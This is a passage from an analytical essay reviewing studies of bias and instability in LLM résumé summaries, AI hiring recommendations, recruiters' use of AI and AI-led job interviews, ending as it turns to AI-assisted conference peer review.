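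The main measure for the evaluative sentence was agency, a classifier's estimate of the probability, from 0 to 1, that a sentence presents someone as acting on their own initiative. Nghiem and colleagues compared the two runs under each name and, for each model, found the change in agency that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. They then calculated the share of name swaps that exceeded it, which would also be 5% if names made no difference. The table shows the result for the two groups whose swap had the largest effect in each model.

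| Model | Average change in agency, same name twice | Average change, names swapped | Swaps with a large change (5% expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.025 | 0.048 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.063 | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.054 | 0.077 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 5.3% |

Changing the name nearly doubled the share of large changes in Gemma's summaries but added almost nothing in GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini looks like the fairest of the four models on this measure, but its wording was also the least stable. Two of its summaries of the same person under the same name differed more than two of Gemma's under different names, so its summary of an applicant depends less on the name and more on chance.

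### What changed with the name

Most features of the digests did not differ meaningfully between groups. Average length differed by at most 0.71 tokens, in digests of roughly 100 tokens, and sentiment by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. A fact-checking program found that the résumé supported most of the factual sentences. One of the researchers reread 50 sentences that the program had scored low and found that 40 were fair paraphrases and three contained invented information.

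In all four models, though, swapping names changed the wording of the last factual sentence at least as much as that of the evaluative sentence, even after allowing for chance. The models may therefore have been reporting different tasks under different names. Nghiem and colleagues sorted the sentences by kind of task (analytical, managerial, technical or social) and found that the share of each kind differed by less than two percentage points between demographic groups. That comparison would miss a model that left a managerial task out of one White applicant's summary and one Black applicant's, because the two omissions would cancel out. The evidence that names don't affect which facts a model includes is therefore weaker than the evidence on length and sentiment.

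The average agency score of the evaluative sentence was also nearly the same for every group, but a few summaries changed a great deal with the name. Llama summarised one résumé for a chief executive's job under different names. Under an Asian woman's name, the evaluative sentence said the applicant had "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" and communicate with stakeholders, and it scored 0.08 for agency. Under a Black man's name, it said the applicant offered "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and it scored 0.90.

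One version credits the applicant with an ability, while the other lists functions as if the applicant already ran them. Neither is false or unkind, and a check for negative language would pass both. Many readers would probably see a smaller gap than 0.82 suggests, since that figure comes from a classifier's response to a few words.

Large changes were more common for résumés with many jobs and less common for those that closely matched the advertisement. They were also concentrated in occupations that require leadership, decision-making or dealing with people. In these cases the model can argue for the applicant in more ways, which may be why small influences can change the wording.

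### What happened to the scores

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the wording could affect a decision by having two LLMs, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, act as hiring managers. The models rated applicants from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and overall fit, based on the résumé alone, the evaluative sentence alone or the full four-sentence digest. Each condition covered 5,000 cases with all eight names. The results below are for fit, with digests written by Gemma. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of an applicant's eight scores.

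| Judge | What it read | Average spread | Cases with a spread of 2 or more | Flip rate at a cut-off of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full digest | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full digest | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

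The flip rate is the chance that two of the eight versions, picked at random, fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If k versions score at least 6, then k(8 − k) pairs contain one pass and one fail, out of 28 possible pairs:

Flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

If six of the eight versions pass, the rate is 6 × 2 / 28, or 43%. It is 25% if seven pass, 57% if four pass, and zero if all eight pass or all eight fail. The rates in the table are averages over 5,000 cases, most of which have a rate of zero. The average would be 8.8% if 35% of applicants had one version whose result differed from the other seven, or if 15% had four versions pass and four fail. Between 15% and 35% of applicants therefore did not get the same result under all eight names.

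Large disagreements were about two and a half times as common when the judge read only the evaluative sentence as when it read the résumé. Scores based on the full digest were about as steady as those based on the résumé, and the flip rate was slightly lower with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On these figures, the danger is in reading the assistant's conclusion without the facts above it, as a busy recruiter with a list of one-line verdicts would.

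The facts in a full digest did not cancel out the effect of an unsteady conclusion. Nghiem and colleagues selected the 10% of cases in which the agency of the evaluative sentence varied most. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 33.9% of these cases had a spread of at least two points when the judge read only that sentence, 15.2% when it read the full digest, and 7.2% when it read the résumé. They interpret this as anchoring. The average spread in these cases was 0.61 points higher than in the remaining cases for the evaluative sentence alone, and 0.42 points higher for the full digest. As a rough check, under the averaging rule, the full-digest difference would be only about 0.15 points if all four sentences had equal weight and the facts were steady. Either the evaluative sentence has far more than a quarter of the total weight, or the factual sentences were also unsteady in these cases.

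The simulation lacks the comparison that makes the rest of the study convincing. The judges never scored eight digests written under one name, so the flip rates combine the effect of the name with chance. Chance probably accounts for much of the total. GPT-4o-mini's evaluative sentences hardly changed with the name, yet the average spread with its digests was 0.80, slightly more than with Gemma's. A flip rate is best understood as the risk that an applicant's result depends on something irrelevant, whether or not that is the name.

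The digests also raised the scores by a much larger amount for reasons unrelated to names. GPT-4o-mini gave the résumés an average of about 5.6 for fit, Gemma's digests of them about 7.0, and its own digests about 7.8. The increase is expected because the prompt asked only for reasons why the applicant fits. With a cut-off of 6, the average applicant would fail on the résumé but pass on the digest. An applicant judged on a résumé would therefore start more than a point behind rivals judged on digests.

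No recruiters took part in the study, so it doesn't show how they respond to AI advice. A recruiter might not notice the difference between "the ability to direct staff" and "staff management", or might be influenced by it more than an LLM would be. The results suggest that cutting the evaluative sentence would make scores steadier, but the judges never read the three factual sentences without it.

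### Directional bias and symmetric instability

When the judges read résumés, they scored some groups higher than others. GPT-4o-mini's average score for fit ranged from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. This directional bias, a consistent advantage or disadvantage for one group, was small and ran contrary to the pattern in the American field experiment with Black names. Other tests of direct scoring have found bias for and against different groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. In the simulation, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini scored Black men slightly above White men.

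The gap between the highest and lowest group fell to 0.04 points with the evaluative sentence alone and to 0.02 with the full digest. A few statistical tests still detected differences in the scores from Gemma's evaluative sentences, but these were negligible. Individual applicants' scores, however, varied more when based on the evaluative sentence than when based on the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, meaning that the result changes when an irrelevant detail changes, but no group consistently gains.

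Much of the fall in directional bias occurred because the digest left out the name, which judges could see and react to on the résumé. Removing the name from the résumé might have worked equally well, but the simulation didn't test this. Summarising may therefore have reduced bias only by hiding the name, while adding a new source of error through its choice of words.

A group-level audit, which compares the pass rates of different groups, cannot detect changes in individual results that cancel out between groups. Suppose an assistant summarises 1,000 applicants' résumés under name A and again under name B. Of these applicants, 450 pass under both names, 450 fail under both, 50 pass only as A, and 50 pass only as B. Each name has a pass rate of 50%, so the audit shows no difference, although the name decided the result for 100 people. If all 100 had passed only as A, the rates would have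 been 55% and 45%, and the audit would have shown the gap. Detecting changes that cancel out requires testing the same person's résumé under more than one name. An employer's ordinary records cannot reveal them because each applicant has only one name.

Nghiem and colleagues argue that summaries that change with the name are unfair even if no group loses, on two grounds. Such changes violate counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's result should stay the same if only their race or gender were different. They also draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who hold that arbitrary exclusion can be wrong if it is systematic, even if it doesn't consistently disfavor one group. The second argument depends on where the instability comes from. If many employers use one assistant and it always describes a certain applicant weakly, that person loses everywhere for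 no reason. If the weak description came from chance, the next employer's summary may be strong, and the applicant's luck evens out over many applications, though not for someone who wants one particular job.

### Finding the unstable cases by running them again

Most cases that changed a lot when the name was swapped also changed a lot when the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues marked a case if swapping any of its eight names for another produced a large change, and marked it separately if any of the eight names produced a large change between its own two runs. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of the cases marked for name swaps were also marked for repeat runs, compared with about 20% if the two had been unrelated. Changing the name seems mainly to affect summaries that were already unstable.

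This lets an employer check summaries without knowing or guessing anyone's race. The assistant writes the summary again, and if the two versions differ a lot, a person reads the file. False alarms should be rare because, judging by the published rates, nearly every case that the repeat runs marked was also unstable under name swaps.

However, the check takes more summaries than it seems to. Nghiem and colleagues say one repeat run is enough to catch about three-quarters of the risky cases, but their figure comes from repeating all eight names, which takes 16 summaries for each applicant. A real applicant has one name. By construction, only about 5% of single repeats show a large change in agency, while 26% to 29% of cases are unstable under name swaps. Even if all of those large changes occurred in unstable cases, a single repeat would catch less than a fifth of the unstable cases. An employer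 would have to repeat the summary many more times or treat smaller changes as a warning, and accept more false alarms.

### Names, typing errors and line breaks

The eight-name design cannot show whether a model responds to the group that a name suggests or simply to a different string of letters. Nghiem and colleagues favour the first explanation, because swaps across racial groups caused more large changes than swaps within one. But all the names in a racial group had the same surname, so a swap across groups changed the surname as well as the first name and altered more of the text than a swap within a group.

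In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison between changing a name across groups and changing it within one, though for ranking résumés rather than summarizing them. They had embedding models rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. Replacing the original name with one from another racial group or the other gender pushed about 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. Replacing it with another name from the same group had a very similar effect.

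Changes unrelated to identity, such as ten typing errors, also pushed some résumés out of the top five. An applicant can lose a place because the software that saved the résumé changed its line breaks. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced the line breaks with spaces, one model, mistral-embed, dropped 73% of its top five.

The same model dropped 63% of the top-five résumés when a woman's name replaced a man's, but only 28% when a man's name replaced a woman's. Other models were biased in the opposite direction. A ranking can therefore be unstable and still favor one group, so instability is not evidence that a system treats groups equally.

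Seshadri and colleagues also had six LLMs summarise résumés under names associated with Black and White men and women. They compared the summaries on reading ease, length, sentiment, subjectivity and regard (how favourably a text presents a person). For each combination of model, measure and settings, they tested whether the average difference between two groups could be due to chance. They detected a difference by race in up to 20% of these tests and by gender in at most 3%. Among these models, Mixtral 8x7B had the most racial differences, at about 17% on average, and Command-R had almost none.

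These are percentages of tests, and a test on hundreds of résumés can detect a difference too small for any reader to notice. Seshadri and colleagues themselves misread the percentages when they conclude that, in the worst case, 20% of the remaining candidates would come across less favourably. They also examine only averages, so they could not have found the symmetric instability that Nghiem and colleagues describe.

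The two studies' average results differ, since Nghiem and colleagues found almost no difference between groups in length or sentiment. The prompts may explain this. Seshadri and colleagues asked for 100 or 200 words on the applicant's suitability and did not forbid names or pronouns. They also gave some résumés extra activities that fitted the supposed identity. For example, the same product manager mentored for Black Girls Code when named Latoya and for Girls Who Code when named Heather. A strict four-sentence format leaves less room for such details to affect the text. Neither study compared the two prompts on the same résumés, so this explanation is a guess.

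Unlike Nghiem and colleagues, Seshadri and colleagues asked people which summaries they preferred. Six HR professionals from the United States, Canada and Britain compared 200 pairs of summaries, each pair describing the same candidate, without seeing the résumé. Four preferred summaries that gave numbers for the candidate's achievements, and one preferred summaries without them. Four modestly preferred summaries limited to professional experience, and the other two were neutral. Three slightly preferred summaries that stressed what the candidate had done personally over ones that stressed the team, but one was strongly against that emphasis.

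That last split matters for the chief executive's digest, because its unstable wording could help or harm an applicant depending on the recruiter. Wording that a classifier scores as high in agency would appeal to some recruiters and put off at least one. The raters only chose which text they preferred, which is a weaker response than deciding whom to interview, and no pair of texts they compared differed because of a name.

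### Gaps that reverse from one occupation to another

An average can also hide a consistent bias. *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026, covers both résumé writing and screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and assigned each applicant's gender at random. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify it from the rest of the text 81% of the time.

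When the models scored applicants, women tended to lose points in occupations dominated by men, and men in occupations dominated by women. These effects cancelled out across all 98 occupations, so the average gap between men and women was close to zero. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. That was enough to lower a woman's chance of passing the first screening by 4.8 percentage points in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women.

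Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same reversal with more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, and men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman.

These reversals are directional bias, because anyone who knows the occupation can predict who will lose. An audit can find them if it compares men and women one occupation at a time, as Carrasco Farré recommends. True symmetric instability will not show up however the applicants are grouped. Nghiem and colleagues pooled their digests across 232 job titles and concluded that no group consistently gained. When they looked at job families separately, they measured how much the wording varied, not whom it favoured. Some of the apparent symmetry in their data could therefore be opposite biases in different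 occupations.

In the PNAS study, asking the models to be neutral left most of the bias in place, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. Adding more specific education and work details to the prompt reduced the stereotypes in the résumés the models wrote, but some of the scoring differences remained.

Keita and colleagues studied what happens when a résumé already contains such stereotypes. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Female versions included words such as "empathetic" and male versions words such as "decisive", while work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short rationale, similar to an evaluative sentence. The rationales described women with more words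 for warmth and fewer for agency. Most of this difference came from the descriptions the researchers had added. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect.

An assistant may pass on a stereotype that it did not add. If a woman has a chatbot write her résumé and the chatbot calls her supportive, an employer's assistant is likely to repeat the word in its summary. Comparing the summary with the résumé would not reveal the problem, and neither would a test that changes only the name.

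The salary estimates varied with the names more than the rationales did. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. A model can evidently describe two people in the same way and still estimate different salaries for them, so fair wording in a summary is weak evidence that the score beside it is fair.

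Keita and colleagues' study dates from November 2026 but includes models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which employers have largely been able to replace with far stronger ones. Some evidence on salary advice comes from newer models. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four LLMs on 80,000 requests for advice on what salary to ask for, and all four recommended higher salaries to users with men's names. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with a Claude model. Advising an applicant is a different task from summarising one for an employer, but the result gives no reason to assume that models stop responding to names as they improve.

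### Identical CVs on commercial platforms

In January and February 2026, the charity Privacy International tested two products that employers buy. Manatal tracks applications and builds profiles of candidates, and Talenteria automates CV screening and video interviews. The charity published its report, *Humanless Resources*, that July. The investigators created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV. Each candidate applied for one of the jobs, as a real person would. Later, all ten applied for the same job. The investigators then repeated both steps for a legal officer.

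Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate would be interviewed or rejected. The candidates differed only in the number attached to a test name, so the scores varied without any change of race or gender. The test is small and covers scores, not summaries, but it shows that the run-to-run variation in the laboratory studies also occurs in software that employers can buy. A recruiter who sees "match: 82%" cannot tell whether a second run would have given 70%.

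Privacy International also submitted a CV that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job advertisement. Unlike the human-written CV, it didn't name the candidate's employers or university, so an evaluator had less to check. Both platforms still tended to score it higher. Because it repeated phrases from the advertisement, the test can't separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of matching words.

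## Recruiters who decide with AI recommendations and notes

Employers who use these tools usually say that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer disagrees with the AI when it is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this by giving people biased recommendations about equally qualified candidates.

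### Choosing three candidates out of five

The 528 participants were Americans from the online panel Prolific. For each job, they read a description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to hide the purpose of the experiment and showed which participants weren't paying attention. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so the team could choose four of similar quality for each job. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student association, signalled race. Half of the 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were well paid, and the other half, such as housekeeper, were badly paid.

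Participants chose candidates once without AI, then three times with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Wilson and colleagues simulated these recommendations. To set the moderate level, they had three language models rank résumés and measured how often White candidates were favored in the top 10%. At the severe level, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw each bias reversed, so the researchers could distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

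The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants picked more White candidates than others. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, badly paid jobs | People, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
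| Moderate bias, as in the real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Severe bias, reversed | 0% | 9.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

Without AI, people showed no reliable preference for either group. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices stayed within about six points of the AI's, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they followed it 85% to 91% of the time.

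The penalty for equally good applicants was large, though smaller than the 90% figure suggests. Wilson and colleagues excluded every trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so in the remaining trials people were choosing which of four qualified candidates to leave out. If nothing distinguished the four, each would have a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended the two White candidates for a well-paid job, people left out one of the other two in about 90% of cases. Each recommended candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others about 55%.

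Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI. Someone who thought it might know something useful could reasonably have used it to break a tie. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but it can't show whether people would accept a clearly weaker candidate because the AI recommended him, since the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Participants still picked him in 15% of the original trials, so some of them were reading carelessly, and careless readers have the most reason to copy a recommendation.

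### Bias that people notice and bias that they miss

After the task, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good the recommendations had been and how much they had mattered. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Those who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a large extent in some conditions. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognised and resisted the familiar stereotype but missed the unfamiliar bias. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds, evaluators will have particular trouble with the name-based changes that Nghiem and colleagues found in résumé digests, which follow no familiar pattern.

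Taking an implicit association test before choosing seemed to help. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status. Half of the participants took it before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. Taking it first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, it instead made people choose the Asian candidates less often for badly paid jobs.

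The University of Washington describes this result as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates it. The timing of the test had a statistically detectable effect on how closely choices matched racial stereotypes about jobs, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. Taking the test first may have made people think about race, but Wilson and colleagues didn't find that those people followed the AI's recommendations less closely.

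The participants were not recruiters, although Norton (2026) called them that in her headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. They were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and no one got or lost a job because of their choices. Participants who reported hiring experience chose much like the others, but most of them had little. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted inconsistent recommendations, so expertise may not protect much against this.

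The participants also saw the AI's recommendations alongside unaltered résumés, so they could check the AI on the same screen. In a digest with an evaluative sentence, the AI gives a verdict and also selects the facts that the evaluator would use to question it. I expect this makes disagreement harder, though the experiment didn't test it.

### What recruiters hand over

Professional recruiters say they use AI for more than picking names from a list. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters for about an hour each between September and December 2025. Nearly all said they made the hiring decisions themselves. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" They said AI did low-level work, such as filtering, note-taking and transcription.

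The recruiters' accounts of an ordinary week make the division less clear. One director of recruitment has Google's Gemini transcribe his conversation with the manager who wants to fill a post, and sort it into themes. His team then uses AI to turn those themes into interview questions and a scoring rubric, with little editing. He said that his company doesn't use AI for any real hiring decisions. His team once assessed candidates with a rubric whose seventh item didn't belong, and nobody had noticed. By the time his staff asked whether they should have asked candidates about it, the item had already distorted the ranking.

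Another recruiter uses an AI note-taker in all his interviews. Afterwards he asks its chatbot to summarise the candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts are available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". The hiring manager may therefore decide from a summary of an interview they didn't hear.

A senior recruiter asks an AI tool to summarise what a candidate said about working with large corporate clients, and enters the summary on the candidate's scorecard. Employers use scorecards so that evaluators judge everyone on the same evidence. Here the evidence under each heading is the AI's wording, and entering it on the scorecard makes it look more official without verifying it.

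The same recruiter has an AI agent screen applicants and moves the roughly 15% it approves to interview "almost blindly". She still feels in control, because she is responsible for the result and the agent does what she tells it. But being responsible for the result isn't the same as controlling it. She could overrule the agent on any applicant, but she has no reason to look at the ones it has rejected. Another recruiter said she trusts her company's filter, so she doesn't need to double-check who it removes.

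Some recruiters had not chosen to work this way. One recruiter's company had set a goal of using more AI in all departments the following year. Others feared falling behind colleagues or competitors. Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure because it produced more applications, many of them irrelevant. One recruiter complained that salespeople were applying for a content editor job.

AI has also made some recruiters suspicious of good applications. Several now take a résumé that fits the advertisement perfectly, once welcome, as a sign that a chatbot wrote it. One treats words in bold type as a warning. Because they trust documents less, they rely more on gut feeling and on whether a person suits the company's culture, which one of them admitted leaves a lot of room for bias. An applicant who matches the job can lose out this way and can't guess that the formatting was the problem.

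Some recruiters worried about their skills. One uses ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she doesn't understand, and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. A junior recruiter feared being unable to do her job without ChatGPT. A chief executive no longer wanted to read long résumés. There were also gains. One recruiter learned to write Excel formulas with ChatGPT's help and can now write some of them alone. The losses matter more to applicants, because an evaluator who has stopped reading résumés is unlikely to catch a mistake in a résumé summary.

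Recruiters reported mixed time savings. One estimated saving 60% of the day, and another said that AI helped "massively". But others spent time writing long prompts, correcting poor results or checking whether applicants were real people, and one said that nobody's placement numbers had risen sharply. Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains were marginal overall. They didn't measure working hours, so their conclusion rests on recruiters' impressions, and it doesn't account for the possibility that recruiters may get used to a saving and stop noticing it.

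### Feeling in control

Interviews are good evidence of what people do and in what order. These interviews show that AI sometimes writes the criteria, questions and notes before a recruiter forms an opinion, which a laboratory experiment on recommendations would not show. But they are weak evidence of how much any of this changes a decision. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" with a profound influence on hiring, but they infer this from its place in the process. If the recruiter would have written the same rubric, the AI saved some typing without affecting the decision. Measuring the effect would require randomly giving some recruiters the AI's rubric or summary and others a human version, then comparing whom they chose.

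Recruiters' own assurances can't establish whether AI influenced them either. Wilson's participants could call the recommendations unimportant and still shift heavily towards them, and the same caution applies to caseworkers who say that a tool did not influence them. A recruiter who reads only a summary has even less basis for judging its influence, because they can't tell from it what they would have thought after reading a different one.

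It is therefore plausible that recruiters rely on AI even when they feel in control, but the evidence for the feeling comes from recruiters and the evidence for the reliance comes from online participants. The 22 recruiters were also an unusual group. Surati and colleagues approached 560 people through LinkedIn, interviewed 19 of them, and found the other three through personal contacts. Everyone had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the sample can't show how common any of these habits are. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and others may have described their checking as more careful than it was.

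Applicants also seem to care about human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to an employer if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. An employer could gain this goodwill even if the manager never reversed a rejection.

### Interviews led by an AI

The strongest evidence that AI can help the person being judged comes from a study in which it interviewed applicants rather than summarizing them. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants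 to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining eligible applicants could choose between the two.

The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Everyone who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, the audio recording and the test results, then decided whether to make an offer.

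| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, and 61% had expected the interviews to be worse.

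Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73.1% of the AI group started the job, against 68.8% of the human group, and 60.1% against 56.5% were still employed after a month. This suggests that the AI group did not get more offers simply because recruiters had become less strict, since weaker hires would be expected to drop out more often. A month is a short time, though, even in an industry with very high turnover. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the hired workers' productivity did not decline either.

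Applicants in the AI group also reported less discrimination. In a survey, 3.30% of respondents in the AI group (62 people) felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group (22 people). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and it measured how applicants felt about the interview, not whether recruiters treated men and women equally when making offers.

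Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers mainly to the AI collecting better information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants also exchanged more turns with the AI, and in the human interviews, more turns were associated with a higher chance of an offer.

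Human recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they ended many more interviews early than the AI did, when an applicant failed some requirement such as living close enough to the site. This saves time when the recruiter is right, but an applicant whom the recruiter has misjudged loses the chance to say anything else. Some AI interviews also ended early, 7% for technical reasons and 5% because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

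The experiment also changed two things at once. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had held themselves, while those in the AI group had never spoken to the applicant and worked from the record. Some of the benefit could therefore come from separating interviewing from judging, since a recruiter who took a dislike to someone on the phone can't easily set it aside afterwards. A group in which one human held the interview and another judged the transcript would have distinguished this effect from that of the AI interviewer.

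### How recruiters used the AI's interviews

Recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. Fewer applicants got the lowest score and more got the middle one, while the share with the top score stayed about the same. The AI seems mostly to have helped applicants who would otherwise have interviewed badly.

But the recruiters also relied on those scores less, so in terms of the averaging rule, the interview's weight fell even though its value rose. When recruiters had done the interview themselves, an applicant whose interview score was one standard deviation higher was about 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer, after adjustment for the recruiter, the job and other factors. When the AI had done it, the difference was about 7 points. The language test counted for more, with the corresponding difference rising from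 11.5 points to 13.7.

These recruiters behaved very differently from Wilson's participants, who followed the AI almost point for point. The recruiters were professionals making real offers, which may have made them more careful. They also had a separate test to fall back on, and the AI gave them a record to judge, without a verdict. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered, but employers can copy the last one.

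All this reading delayed job offers. Among successful applicants who had applied remotely, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. AI interviews happened sooner, but not by enough to offset the longer wait, so the whole process from application to first day at work took 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a human one.

The results come from entry-level jobs with a standard list of questions. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks the current technology is best suited to structured roles with many applicants. He became an unpaid adviser to PSG Global Solutions after the study ended, which the paper discloses. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

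### Adding to the file or cutting it down

Evaluators can learn about an applicant through an AI interviewer or an AI summariser. The interviewer adds evidence to the file while the applicant can still explain, whereas the summariser can only keep or omit what is already there.

The invented hospital manager's full file scores 0.5, below the cut-off of 1. Suppose an AI asks about the cancelled project in a short screening call. The manager explains that the supplier went bankrupt, and the evaluator, who can check this, raises the value of the overrun from −2 to 0. The score becomes (3 + 2 + 0 − 1) / 4, or 1.0, and the manager gets the full interview. Leaving the overrun out of a digest had the same effect, but here the evaluator knows about the overrun and the explanation for it.

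Fuller questioning won't help applicants who reveal a weakness that a shorter interview would have missed, and the experiment's averages don't show how many do. PSG could make more offers because it was hiring everyone above a certain standard for clients who needed a steady supply of staff. With one vacancy and fifty applicants, anyone who got the job because of a better interview would be taking it from someone else.

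Asking everyone the same questions also makes applicants easier to compare, but only if the employer treats them all alike. In the group that could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when an employer treats that choice as a sign of ability. In their model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. With such an employer, someone who picked the AI because it could call that evening would unknowingly have hurt their chances.

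Employers can also combine the two uses of AI. Recruiters who spend days reviewing AI interviews make offers more slowly, so their employers will be tempted to have another AI summarise the interviews. Applicants would still answer questions on nine topics, but recruiters might read about only three. PSG's recruiters had the transcript, the recording and the test results, so their better outcomes are not evidence that summaries of the same interviews would have worked as well.

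## Conference reviewers who read papers with AI help

Like recruiters, researchers who review papers have more to read than they have time for. Many now ask an LLM to explain a paper or help with the review. The interviews with recruiters could not establish how much AI affects decisions. In 2026 the organisers of a large machine learning conference tested this with reviewers by allowing some to use LLMs and forbidding others to.

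### How a conference chooses papers

In computer science, conferences publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as its example. Reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, bid for the papers they want to read, and an algorithm makes the assignments. Each paper typically gets three or more reviews, each with a written assessment, a score and a rating of the reviewer's own confidence. The authors read the reviews and can reply. An area chair then weighs everything and recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs make the final decision. Here the file is the paper, the evaluator is the reviewer and the subject is the author. Authors can correct a mistake in a review, but they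 don't see any LLM output about their paper that the reviewer read.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

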